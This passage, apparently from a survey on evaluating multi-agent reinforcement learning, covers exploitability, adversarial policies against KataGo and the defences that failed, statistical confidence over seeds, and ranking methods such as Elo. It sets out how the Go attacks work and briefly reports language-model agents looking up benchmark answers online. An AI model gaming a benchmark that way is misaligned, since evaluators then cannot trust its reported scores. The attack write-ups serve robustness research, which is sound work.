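They compared four specialised methods with three general policy gradient methods, including PPO. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings with three training seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds. Across the five games, this took 7,000 runs, 5,250 for tuning and 1,750 for the final comparison.

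None of the specialised methods outperformed the general policy gradient methods. ESCHER, which is based on CFR, was never competitive. PSRO, based on double oracle, did badly in most games, though some of its runs found an equilibrium in the Hex variant that the first player can always win. NFSP, based on fictitious play, and R-NaD, a policy gradient method designed for such games, sometimes matched or came close to the general methods but usually did worse.

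Rudolph and colleagues had predicted this result and also did the tuning, so they published every run for others to check. They caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one method from each specialised family, and that longer training might change the ranking. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that policy gradients are best in general, but it is good evidence that a convergence proof for tabular methods is a poor guide to how exploitable a neural network will be.

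*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, May 2026) reported a further improvement with a method called VRPO. PPO evaluates an action partly by what happens later in the game, which depends on the random actions that follow. With a single agent, this randomness tends to fade as training progresses, but an equilibrium policy often has to stay random. VRPO reduces the resulting noise by averaging a critic's estimates over all the actions the policy might take next. On three of the five games, it lowered exact exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with tuned baselines, while using about 5 per cent more computation.

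That reduction is relative, so it would lower a policy's exploitability from 0.20 to 0.17, for example, and leave it quite exploitable. Fan and Farina also trained an agent for no-limit poker, where calculating exploitability exactly isn't feasible. The agent finished slightly ahead of Slumbot, an established poker program, over a million hands, but this result doesn't measure how much a worst-case opponent would win.

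### Training an opponent

If a game is too large for an exact calculation, researchers can hold the policy fixed and train an agent to beat it. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, did this with Solly, their agent for liar's poker. In this bluffing game, players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hands combined. In a small two-player version, Solly lost an average of 0.04 units per hand to elite human players. The standard error after 100 hands was 0.10, so the result is consistent with breaking even. But an opponent trained to beat Solly won 0.12 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.03.

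Exploitability is the most that any opponent can win, so the amount one opponent wins is a lower bound. If an opponent wins 0.12 per hand on average over both roles, the exploitability is at least 0.12, apart from sampling error, and could be much higher. Dewey and colleagues tried a larger network for the opponent, and it did no better. This makes a serious undiscovered weakness less likely but doesn't rule one out, because two networks that learn in the same way may both fail to find the same weakness.

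Training an opponent against a policy can prove that the policy is exploitable, but not that it is robust. If the opponent wins 90 per cent of a large number of games, the policy has a serious weakness. If the opponent wins none, the policy may be robust, or the opponent's training may have failed.

Certifying robustness requires an upper bound on what any opponent can earn. As with teams, assuming that the opponent has extra information gives such a bound. In the earlier example with a hidden mark, an opponent who saw the mark would win when it was in the centre and draw when it was in the corner, for an average of 0.6. The real opponent therefore can't earn more than 0.6, but the most it can actually earn is 0.2. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees the player's throw always wins, so this method gives an upper bound of 1 for every policy.

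Looking for weaknesses without training an opponent takes less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that does this by searching for situations in which a policy fails. It works with any type of agent, but as with training an opponent, failing to find a weakness doesn't prove that there is none.

### The attack on KataGo

The best-known case of a trained opponent exposing weaknesses in a strong policy comes from Go. KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than the best human players. Before each move, it uses its neural network to explore possible continuations. How well it plays depends largely on the number of search steps, called visits.

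Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo's strongest network of 2022. They could run the network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first trained against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

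Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then blocked such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. Someone who stopped testing there might have concluded that KataGo was now safe.

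They instead trained a new adversary against the repaired version, and it exploited a different weakness. This adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

This "cyclic" attack also worked against KataGo without the repair. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search gave KataGo only limited protection. In tests of 50 games each, the adversary won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, where one move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

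If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's 97.3 per cent win rate gives it an average score of about 0.95 per game. Assuming the players took each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was therefore at least about 0.95 out of a possible 1, close to that of a player who always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors. Yet the adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo, so the three beat one another in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do.

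Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later put the figure at 10 per cent.

### Three defences that failed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

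Tseng and colleagues tested this defence again on later networks and also tested two other defences. For the first, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. For the second, they trained a new Go program based on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional neural network, which processes the board in small patches.

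They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the computing power used to train each adversary as a share of that used for the program it attacked.

| Defence | Attack | Visits of the defended program | Adversary's computing power | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
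| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 5% | 81% |
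| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and plans to take one back, but a rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The other attacks in the table are all variants of the original cyclic attack, with differences in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Humans find them all about equally easy to stop, but KataGo's networks learned to stop particular variants and not the attack in general.

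The figure of 467 per cent is high because Tseng and colleagues trained the vision transformer for a fairly short time, and because the total includes the training of the original adversary, on which the new one was built. The additional training took less computing power than the transformer's own. The transformer was also weaker than KataGo, reaching the level of top human players only at about 32,768 visits. Its defeat is good evidence that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the weakness, but not that every program using a vision transformer could be attacked with little computing power.

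The nine-round experiment also shows that a failed attack can easily give false reassurance. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. More search had not solved the problem, because the adversary from the final round won 59 per cent at 4,096 visits against the same network. Similarly, the networks from rounds five, six and eight held up well against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the final adversary could beat them all.

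A high win rate can also reflect greater overall playing strength rather than a specific weakness in the opponent. KataGo's undefended 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the final defended one when both used 4,096 visits, more than the adversary's 59 per cent. This suggests that the defence had somewhat weakened the network's ordinary play. The adversary's wins do reveal a specific weakness, because they come from a strategy that human amateurs can easily counter.

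Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo robust, if new attacks could be found with less computation. They also suggest methods such as PSRO, which train against a varied population of opponents. PSRO did poorly in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, though the games in it are very different from Go.

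### Go in 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since those tests. Its developers added support for transformers in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. According to KataGo's website, the transformers are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. But KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, and years of self-play had not revealed the cyclic weakness. Training to fix particular blind spots continued through 2025, according to the site's *Extra Networks* page, but the page doesn't show how well it worked against new attacks.

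In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a cautious final game in which Shin avoided fights and secured territory, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Because of the head start, the result isn't a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability in normal games. It also doesn't show whether cyclic attacks still work.

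The robustness of the new networks therefore remains an open question. The failure of the earlier vision transformer suggests that changing the architecture is not enough, although Tseng and colleagues note that another group found a hybrid of the two network types more robust but still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues beat every defended program they attacked, so it would be unwise to assume the new networks are safe until someone has trained new adversaries against them.

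### Are such opponents realistic?

One might object that a worst-case opponent is too artificial to matter. Wang and colleagues' adversary could query KataGo's network without limit, KataGo did not adapt during the attack, and the training would have taken a single powerful graphics processor about six years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before, even though many people had used KataGo since 2019.

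But people can use the cyclic attack without any of these advantages. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other Go programs. An attacker may therefore be able to develop a method on an open-source system and use it on one whose network is secret.

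The gift attack is harder to copy. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, people find it difficult to learn, and it requires more precision when KataGo searches more. The site includes a game in which a person used it to beat the December 2023 network, but the network was playing with only one visit per move.

Reporting what an attack requires, as well as how often it wins, is therefore useful. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Here too, an experiment can only prove a weakness, because an undiscovered attack may need less computing power. They also propose a standard called human robustness, under which a program should not lose games that a person with ordinary skill could have saved by taking over at the right moment. None of the defended programs met this standard.

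Exploitability measures how much a policy could lose, but not how likely it is to meet an opponent who can make it lose that much, so how much it matters depends on who the policy will face. Somebody who uses KataGo to analyse their own games is unlikely to come across a cyclic attack, but anyone who bets on its matches should worry about one.

### More than two players, or mixed interests

Exploitability is harder to interpret outside two-player zero-sum games. Fan and Farina extend the definition to n players by averaging how much each could gain by changing its policy alone:

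expl(π) = (1/n) × [ Δ₁(π) + … + Δₙ(π) ], where Δᵢ(π) = max Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π)

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all players except i. In a two-player zero-sum game, this formula is the same as the earlier one because the players' current returns add up to 0. With more players, it still measures how close the joint policy is to a Nash equilibrium, but it no longer measures how much a player could lose.

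In the earlier coin game with three players, tossing fair coins has an exploitability of 0, but two players can make the third lose if they both always show heads. Averaging can also hide a large individual incentive. If ten agents have an average possible gain of 0.1, one may be able to gain 1 while the others can gain nothing.

Dewey and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested Solly in a three-player game. They trained an opponent to play against two copies of Solly, and it won about 0.25 units per round, so each copy lost about 0.125 on average. A perfect single opponent might win more, and even knowing exactly how much would not give an upper limit on Solly's losses against two opponents working together. Dewey and colleagues therefore relied mainly on games against elite human players.

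When interests are mixed, an opponent that maximises its own return may behave quite differently from one that tries to harm the agent. In a team, designing for the worst case can lead to the wrong policy. In the earlier team game, where both playing left earns 10 and both playing right earns 2, an agent that always plays left gets 0 if its partner plays right. The policy with the highest guaranteed average return plays left only one time in six and earns about 1.67 on average whatever the partner does. If the partner always plays left, this policy gives up more than 8 of the 10 points available.

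## How far a measured average can be trusted

Most studies of MARL run the trained agents in a simulator and report an average, such as the mean return or the share of games won. They neither bound the optimality gap nor train a worst-case opponent.

People use such averages both to judge how well the joint policy of a particular set of trained agents performs before installing them, and to judge how good an algorithm's policies tend to be when choosing an algorithm. Training involves chance, so the same algorithm with another training seed yields another policy. A million test episodes therefore measure one policy very precisely but provide little information about what the next training run would produce.

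Similarly, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, accepts a single seed for some measurements if the results vary little within the trial, but not for claims that a change in training improved a model.

### Testing one policy

Suppose we fix the joint policy and the simulator, and run n independent episodes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how likely the measured success rate p̂ is to be far from the true rate p:

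P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95 per cent confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for n, which gives n = ln(40) / (2ε²). To be within 0.01 of the true rate, we need 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,445 episodes.

| Episodes | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 32 | 24 percentage points |
| 320 | 7.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 18,445 | 1 point |
| 1.84 million | 0.1 points |

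This guarantee holds for any number of agents, however they were trained. It also covers returns that lie within a known range, with the margin expressed as a share of that range. For example, the adversary that won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo almost certainly has a true win rate of at least 93 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it allows for any true rate. The usual bell-curve approximation needs about 9,600 episodes for a margin of one percentage point when the true rate is 50 per cent, and fewer when it is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

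The episodes have to be independent, so 18,445 steps of one long episode don't qualify. The guarantee also covers only the partners, opponents and conditions in the simulator. And a large sample doesn't help if the agents can cheat. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran language-model agents 21,730 times and found that some looked up a benchmark's answers online.

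### Rare failures

Hoeffding's inequality is of little use for rare failures, because it requires 1.8 trillion episodes to measure a failure rate to within one in a million. If no failures occur, a simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. The probability that a policy with failure rate p completes n episodes without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n, so n episodes without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

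After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the policy may still fail three times in a thousand. Showing that it fails less than once in a million episodes takes about three million episodes with no failures, or 4.7 million with one. If each episode represents a day of operating a power grid, three million episodes are about 8,200 years, so they can only be run in a simulator.

The rule applies to a single policy and a test of fixed length. If engineers retrain the agents after a failure, they have a new policy and must start counting again. The rule also fails if they test many candidates and keep whichever passes. Suppose 20 policies all have a failure rate of 3/n. Each has a 5 per cent chance of getting through n episodes without failing, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. Engineers who select a policy this way should test it again on new episodes.

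### Testing an algorithm

To evaluate an algorithm, we have to treat each training run as one observation. Suppose we train R policies and test each on E episodes. The variance of the overall average is:

σ²(runs)/R + σ²(episodes)/(R × E)

Here σ²(runs) is the variance in true performance across policies, and σ²(episodes) is the variance in one policy's results across episodes. Running more episodes per policy reduces only the second term.

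For example, suppose the policies' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and individual game results have one of 50. Testing five policies on 32 games each gives an average win rate with a standard error of 6.0 points. With 320 games each, the standard error falls to 4.6, and even unlimited games would reduce it only to 4.5. Testing ten policies on 160 games each takes the same total number of games as testing five on 320, but gives a standard error of 3.4.

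The standard deviation of scores from only a few runs is itself an uncertain estimate. Student's t-distribution allows for this, provided the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The 95 per cent confidence interval is then the mean plus or minus a multiple of that standard deviation.

| Training runs | 95% interval for the algorithm's mean |
|---|---|
| 3 | mean ± 2.48 s |
| 5 | mean ± 1.24 s |
| 10 | mean ± 0.72 s |
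| 20 | mean ± 0.47 s |

If five runs have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 5, the algorithm's true mean probably lies between 73.8 and 86.2. The score of a single new run is harder to predict. Its 95 per cent range is the mean plus or minus 3.04 standard deviations, or about 65 to 95.

### Summarising several runs

The mean can be misleading when some training runs fail completely. Suppose eight runs score 5, 60, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 83. The mean is 65, although six of the eight runs score at least 70. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, which gives 73. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends it because it is less sensitive to extreme results than the mean and varies less from sample to sample than the median.

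The interquartile mean describes a typical run, but an operator who trains only once might get the policy that scores 5. The interquartile mean would still be 73 if that policy scored −1,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does reflect such low scores, because it averages only the worst results. For the worst quarter of these runs, it is 32.5.

The bootstrap calculates an interval without assuming a bell curve. A computer draws many new samples from the observed scores, allowing repeats, calculates the average of each sample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of these averages. But the bootstrap can only reuse scores that have occurred. If one training run in ten fails, there is a 59 per cent chance that five runs include no failure, and then none of the new samples will include one. With five runs on a single task, the bootstrap interval is also too narrow, at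 about ±0.78 s instead of ±1.24 s. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons, but advises checking whether the scores suit a t-interval, since the bootstrap generally needs more data.

Agarwal and colleagues get more data by combining tasks. Their stratified bootstrap redraws the runs separately for each task and then calculates one average over all tasks. On 26 Atari video games, the resulting confidence intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Each interval describes the average over all tasks, so it can be narrow even when the algorithm is unreliable on one of them.

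Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a new run of one algorithm beats a new run of another on a randomly chosen task. Five runs of each algorithm make 25 pairs per task, and if the first algorithm wins 20 of them, the estimate for that task is 80 per cent. This measure ignores the size of the wins. On one set of 16 games, they found that several published improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70 per cent, where 50 means no advantage.

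### Tuning and selection

Averages are also too high if researchers use the same scores to choose a winner and to report its performance. Suppose someone tries 21 combinations of settings with three seeds each, and all 21 are equally good. By luck alone, the winner's average will typically exceed its true mean by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of single runs. Training the winner again with new seeds removes this bias, as Rudolph and colleagues did in their comparison of methods for zero-sum games.

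Tuning also brings real improvements, so a carefully tuned new method may beat an untuned old one even if the two would perform equally well with the same tuning. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recommend giving every method the same computing budget for tuning.

The same bias arises when researchers pick the best checkpoint, the saved policy that scored highest during training. A run of two million steps with a test every 10,000 steps has 200 tests. If the true win rate is 50 per cent throughout and each test has 32 episodes, the best test will show about 74 per cent. Keeping the best checkpoint is sensible, but its score needs to come from new episodes, and Gorsane and colleagues recommend using 320 of them.

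Reporting the best training run is legitimate if the user will also train several policies, test them and keep the best. Someone who can train only one policy should expect a result closer to the average, which can be clearly worse, as in Bhustali and colleagues' parallel maintenance system.

### The protocols of 2021 and 2022

To find out how many runs a reliable comparison needs, Agarwal and colleagues trained five single-agent algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. Most papers had used three or five runs. With the median score across games, reliably detecting a 25 per cent improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10 per cent improvement took 100. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs. They also found that one algorithm had seemed better than another only because its developers reported the highest score reached during training.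 Scoring both algorithms the same way reversed the ranking.

Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative MARL from 2016 to 2022. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. Many used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small video game battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. The reported win rates of QMIX, the most popular algorithm in these papers, differed widely on the same battle map, even between papers that used the same game version and length of training.

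The choice of maps could also change how algorithms compared. In the original SMAC data, with five runs on each of 14 maps, QMIX beat VDN. When Gorsane and colleagues kept only six of the maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. Many papers used about six maps, so researchers could have picked a favourable set, perhaps without meaning to.

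Under the protocol, researchers train each algorithm ten times, test it for 32 episodes every 10,000 steps, and run the best policy found for 320 new episodes. They combine results across tasks using the interquartile mean and the stratified bootstrap. They are also expected to publish their settings, code and raw results, and environment designers are expected to fix the set of tasks in advance.

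One weakness of the protocol is that, as worded, it calculates the interval for a single task over test episodes. That interval shows how precisely the researchers tested their policies, but not how much the algorithm's results vary between seeds. The interval across tasks does use the training runs.

Its scores are also weak evidence of optimality, because on each task the protocol gives the highest return among the compared algorithms a score of 1 and the lowest a score of 0. If a study of the climbing game included only algorithms that earned between 150 and 175 of the possible 275, one that earned 175 would score 1. Both protocols include a measure called the "optimality gap", which is the average shortfall from a chosen target score, such as human performance, rather than from the optimum.

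### Five seeds in 2026

Testing with five random seeds remains common. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* recommends at least five as a compromise between statistical validity and the amount of computing required. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five in *MAGIC* to test a method that rewards agents for actions that improve their teammates' later situation. The method had the highest average win rate on all six of their StarCraft maps.

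They report the standard deviation for each map, so readers can calculate the intervals. On the corridor map, MAGIC won 83.4 per cent of games with a standard deviation of 3.2, giving an interval of 79.4 to 87.4. Its strongest rival's interval is 67.5 to 77.7, so MAGIC's lead there is convincing. On the easiest map, MAGIC's interval is 95.9 to 99.7 and its rival's is 93.0 to 97.4. These overlap, which doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. If we treat the runs as independent, the interval for the difference is 0.2 to 5.0 points, so MAGIC is probably better, though perhaps only slightly.

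Five seeds are too few to support some of the small differences that Yu and colleagues report. They write that MAGIC without one of its components still improves on plain MAPPO on all three maps tested. On one of these maps, the averages are 91.8 and 90.5 per cent, but the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +6 points, so the results are also consistent with no improvement.

Tuning may explain part of MAGIC's lead. Yu and colleagues tried six values for how many steps ahead the method predicts, using three of the test maps, and the value in their main results was the best on all three. The rival methods ran with their official or recommended settings where these existed. But on corridor, MAGIC also beat its strongest rival when predicting two or five steps ahead, so its lead there doesn't depend on one exact value.

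One MAGIC run on one map takes 11.4 hours on a graphics card, so running five more seeds on all six maps would have taken 342 hours, or about two weeks, on a single card, not counting reruns of the other methods.

### Several measures for building energy

*Characterizing MARL for Energy Control* (Khouja, Jendoubi and colleagues, 2026) followed the 2022 protocol more closely. It used CityLearn, a simulator of buildings that manage their own energy. Six agents each control the battery, hot-water storage and cooling of one home. Their shared reward gives equal weight to comfort, electricity use, smooth demand and the use of solar power.

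The study compared MAPPO with two algorithms whose agents learn independently, IPPO (independent PPO) and SAC (soft actor-critic, which rewards varied behaviour). Each had versions with and without memory, for six in total. Khouja and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately, trying 21 combinations of settings with three seeds each. They then trained with ten seeds and tested the best checkpoints on 640 episodes.

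| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Overall score, interquartile mean | IPPO without memory was best, and MAPPO varied widely between seeds |
| Overall score, CVaR | IPPO without memory was best |
| Sudden changes in demand | Memory helped, and IPPO with memory was best |
| Carbon emissions | All six were similar |
| Discomfort | IPPO without memory and SAC with memory were about equally good |
| Battery use | Memory led to shallower discharges for IPPO and SAC, which should make batteries last longer |

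An operator who cares most about smooth demand or battery life should choose the version of IPPO with memory, even though memory seems useless when judged by the overall score alone. The separate measures also help readers check the paper's summary. The paper concludes that SAC excels at keeping carbon emissions low, but the detailed results show only small differences, and MAPPO sometimes has the lowest emissions.

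Khouja and colleagues also estimated how much each agent contributes by comparing the team's reward with and without that agent's actions. The difference was typically at most 0.05 per step, against an average reward of −0.78. They see this as a sign of robustness, since the other homes cope if one agent goes offline. But such a small difference suggests that the task needs little coordination, so IPPO's advantage over MAPPO may not hold on tasks that need more.

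The 640 episodes make the scores precise only for the three months of data in the simulator. Khouja and colleagues trained and tested on those same three months, so their intervals don't cover a summer with different weather. The organisers of the contest that supplied the data had tested entries on three hidden months.

### Tests before explanations

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) trained 16 algorithms on 20 simulated relationships in which agents partly cooperate and partly compete, such as joint ventures and online marketplaces. They used three versions of the reward and seven seeds. The whole study took 25,708 training runs and cost about $10,500, which shows that running many seeds is affordable when the simulations are small.

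Even an average over seven seeds could mislead. When Pant and Yu added more seeds, the average returns of four algorithms in a simulated marketplace fell by 59 to 93 per cent. The scores seemed to form two clusters, one around 3,000 and the other above 40,000, and most of the original seeds had landed in the upper one. A t-interval would be unreliable here because the scores are far from normally distributed and the mean lies in a gap where hardly any runs score.

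Pant and Yu explain such a pattern only after a statistical test that needs little computation. They call these tests statistical gates. For apparent clusters, they use Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the scores are from the closest distribution with a single peak. For two of the algorithms, MATD3 and MADDPG, the p-values were 0.0036 and 0.0050, so scores this far from a single peak would be very unlikely if the true distribution had only one. For a third, M3DDPG, the p-value was 0.349, so they did not claim that its scores formed two clusters, although they appeared to in the plot.

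This is a useful practice, but the test supports less than the paper concludes. The 16 scores for each algorithm combine runs with different versions of the reward, so the clusters may be partly due to the reward rather than the seed. The paper also says M3DDPG's results have a single peak, but with only 16 scores the test could easily have missed a second one.

Another gate checks whether a badly chosen setting caused a failure. In one task, IPPO often stopped exploring and settled on a single extreme action. Pant and Yu varied the bonus for random behaviour from half its default value to 20 times the default, and most runs still failed the same way. This rules out too small a bonus as the explanation, at least within that range.

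They also decided in advance how to treat missing results. The tables use one symbol for runs that broke down numerically and another for runs that would have taken too long. The averages openly exclude both. Without such marks, an algorithm that crashes on the hardest tasks could look better than one that finishes them with a low score.

Pant and Yu kept each algorithm's settings fixed across all environments, mostly using the defaults from the original papers. This treats the algorithms equally, but it favours those whose defaults suit these tasks, so the rankings may change with tuning.

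## Whether results hold with new partners, opponents and conditions

A score in a multi-agent test depends on both the policy and the other agents in the test. In the earlier team game, an agent that always plays left earns 10 with a partner who plays left and 0 with a partner who plays right. Running more test episodes with one partner would make that score more precise, but it wouldn't show how the agent would score with the other.

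Results depend just as much on the opponent. One way to look for an opponent that an agent plays badly against is to train an adversary, as researchers did against KataGo. Most studies instead have a group of agents play one another and rank them by the results, so the ranking depends on which agents are in the group.

### Policies that beat one another in a circle

The most common ranking method is Elo, which comes from chess. Each player i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted probability that player i beats player j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

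p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

Under the Elo system, two players with equal ratings should each win half their games against each other, and a player rated 100 points higher than an opponent should win 64 per cent. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, explain that a single number per player can't describe policies that beat one another in a circle. Suppose A wins 70 per cent of its games against B, B wins 70 per cent against C, and C wins 70 per cent against A. Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts 50 per cent for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

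The ranking also changes if someone adds copies of a policy, which is common because researchers often enter several checkpoints from one training run. The table shows the result of adding two more copies of C when every policy plays every other policy equally often.

| Policy | Average win rate, one copy of each | Average win rate, three copies of C | Elo relative to C, three copies of C |
|---|---|---|---|
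| A | 50% | 40% | −57 |
| B | 50% | 60% | +57 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |

B now has a higher Elo rating than A because it plays more games against opponents it beats, although no agent's play has changed. The ratings predict that B will win 66 per cent of its games against A, but A wins 70 per cent.

Adding copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when no agents beat each other in a cycle. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. With one copy of each, the best-fitting ratings predict that A will beat C in about 78 per cent of games. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63 per cent, because most of the data now come from close games against B.

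### Ranking by equilibrium or by vote

Nash averaging avoids the problem with copies. It treats the table of match results as a zero-sum game in which two players each pick a policy, and it rates every policy by its average result against the equilibrium of that game. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across the policies. In the circle, each player picks A, B and C a third of the time each at equilibrium. When C has three copies, they share C's third, so all the ratings stay equal. Lanctot and colleagues object that the method needs scores on a common scale, may ignore most of the available tasks, and can give very different ratings depending on which agents take part.

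Some researchers prefer to treat each game or task as a voter who ranks the agents. Suppose three agents compete in five events. C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. C beats each rival in most events, which makes it the Condorcet winner in voting theory. But Elo rates A and C equally because each has six pairwise wins in total.

Lanctot and colleagues compared nine voting rules. Only maximal lotteries always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, ignores copies of a policy, and keeps the same winner when two sets of results that agree on it are merged. It returns probabilities instead of a ranking. For the circle, it gives each of the three policies a probability of one third, which correctly indicates that none is best. A drawback of voting methods is that they ignore how large each win was.

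With more than two players, or with mixed interests, a game may have many Nash equilibria that would give different ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses coarse correlated equilibria instead. It selects the equilibrium that players would lose the most by leaving, and rates each policy by what a player would gain on average if only that player switched to it. This gain is never above zero, and linear programming can compute it efficiently. Adding copies of a policy doesn't change the ratings, and this was the first method to achieve that for general games with any number of players.

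How much the choice of ranking method matters depends on the data. *Game Arena* (2026) reports 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, among eight language models. The results contained no circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and Elo and the voting methods produced the same order. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers expected circles among their 16 algorithms and used α-Rank, which estimates how common each algorithm would be in the long run in an evolving population. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) ranks card-playing agents both by a rating similar to Elo and by the number of opponents they beat. The two rankings can disagree because a lopsided win raises the rating more than a narrow one, but either counts as one opponent beaten.

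Elo also did well in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026), which compared how quickly ranking methods approach the correct order as results come in. Elo was consistently reliable, although a newer voting-based method beat it on data from Atari games. The study generated its artificial data as noisy versions of one correct order, and each Atari agent played alone. The results therefore support using Elo when a correct order exists, but they are weak evidence about cases where agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

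The safest practice is to publish the whole table of match results (1,225 pairings for 50 agents), so that readers can compute any of these rankings. But even a complete table covers only the agents in it. KataGo would have ranked first among Go players under any of these methods before researchers trained an adversary against it.

### Simple algorithms against a broad field

A new algorithm may look good because its designers tested it against only a few others. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) found that most earlier experiments were small and served to promote a new method. One experiment compared two algorithms on a single game, with a single run. The experiments for *AWESOME* covered three algorithms and two games from different families.

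Zawadzki and colleagues built shared test software and ran a much larger comparison on repeated two-player games. They measured average reward and the properties that theorists had used instead, such as convergence to equilibrium. Q-learning, which treats the opponent as part of the environment, outperformed many newer algorithms designed for games. Some of those algorithms had convergence proofs, which Q-learning lacks when its opponent is also learning.

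One algorithm in the comparison, called "determined", picks the single-round equilibrium that gives it the highest reward and plays its part in that equilibrium forever. This can work well against an opponent that adapts. But two determined players may each play for a different equilibrium, like the couple who go to the opera and the football separately. The algorithm's average reward therefore depends on how many of its opponents don't adapt.

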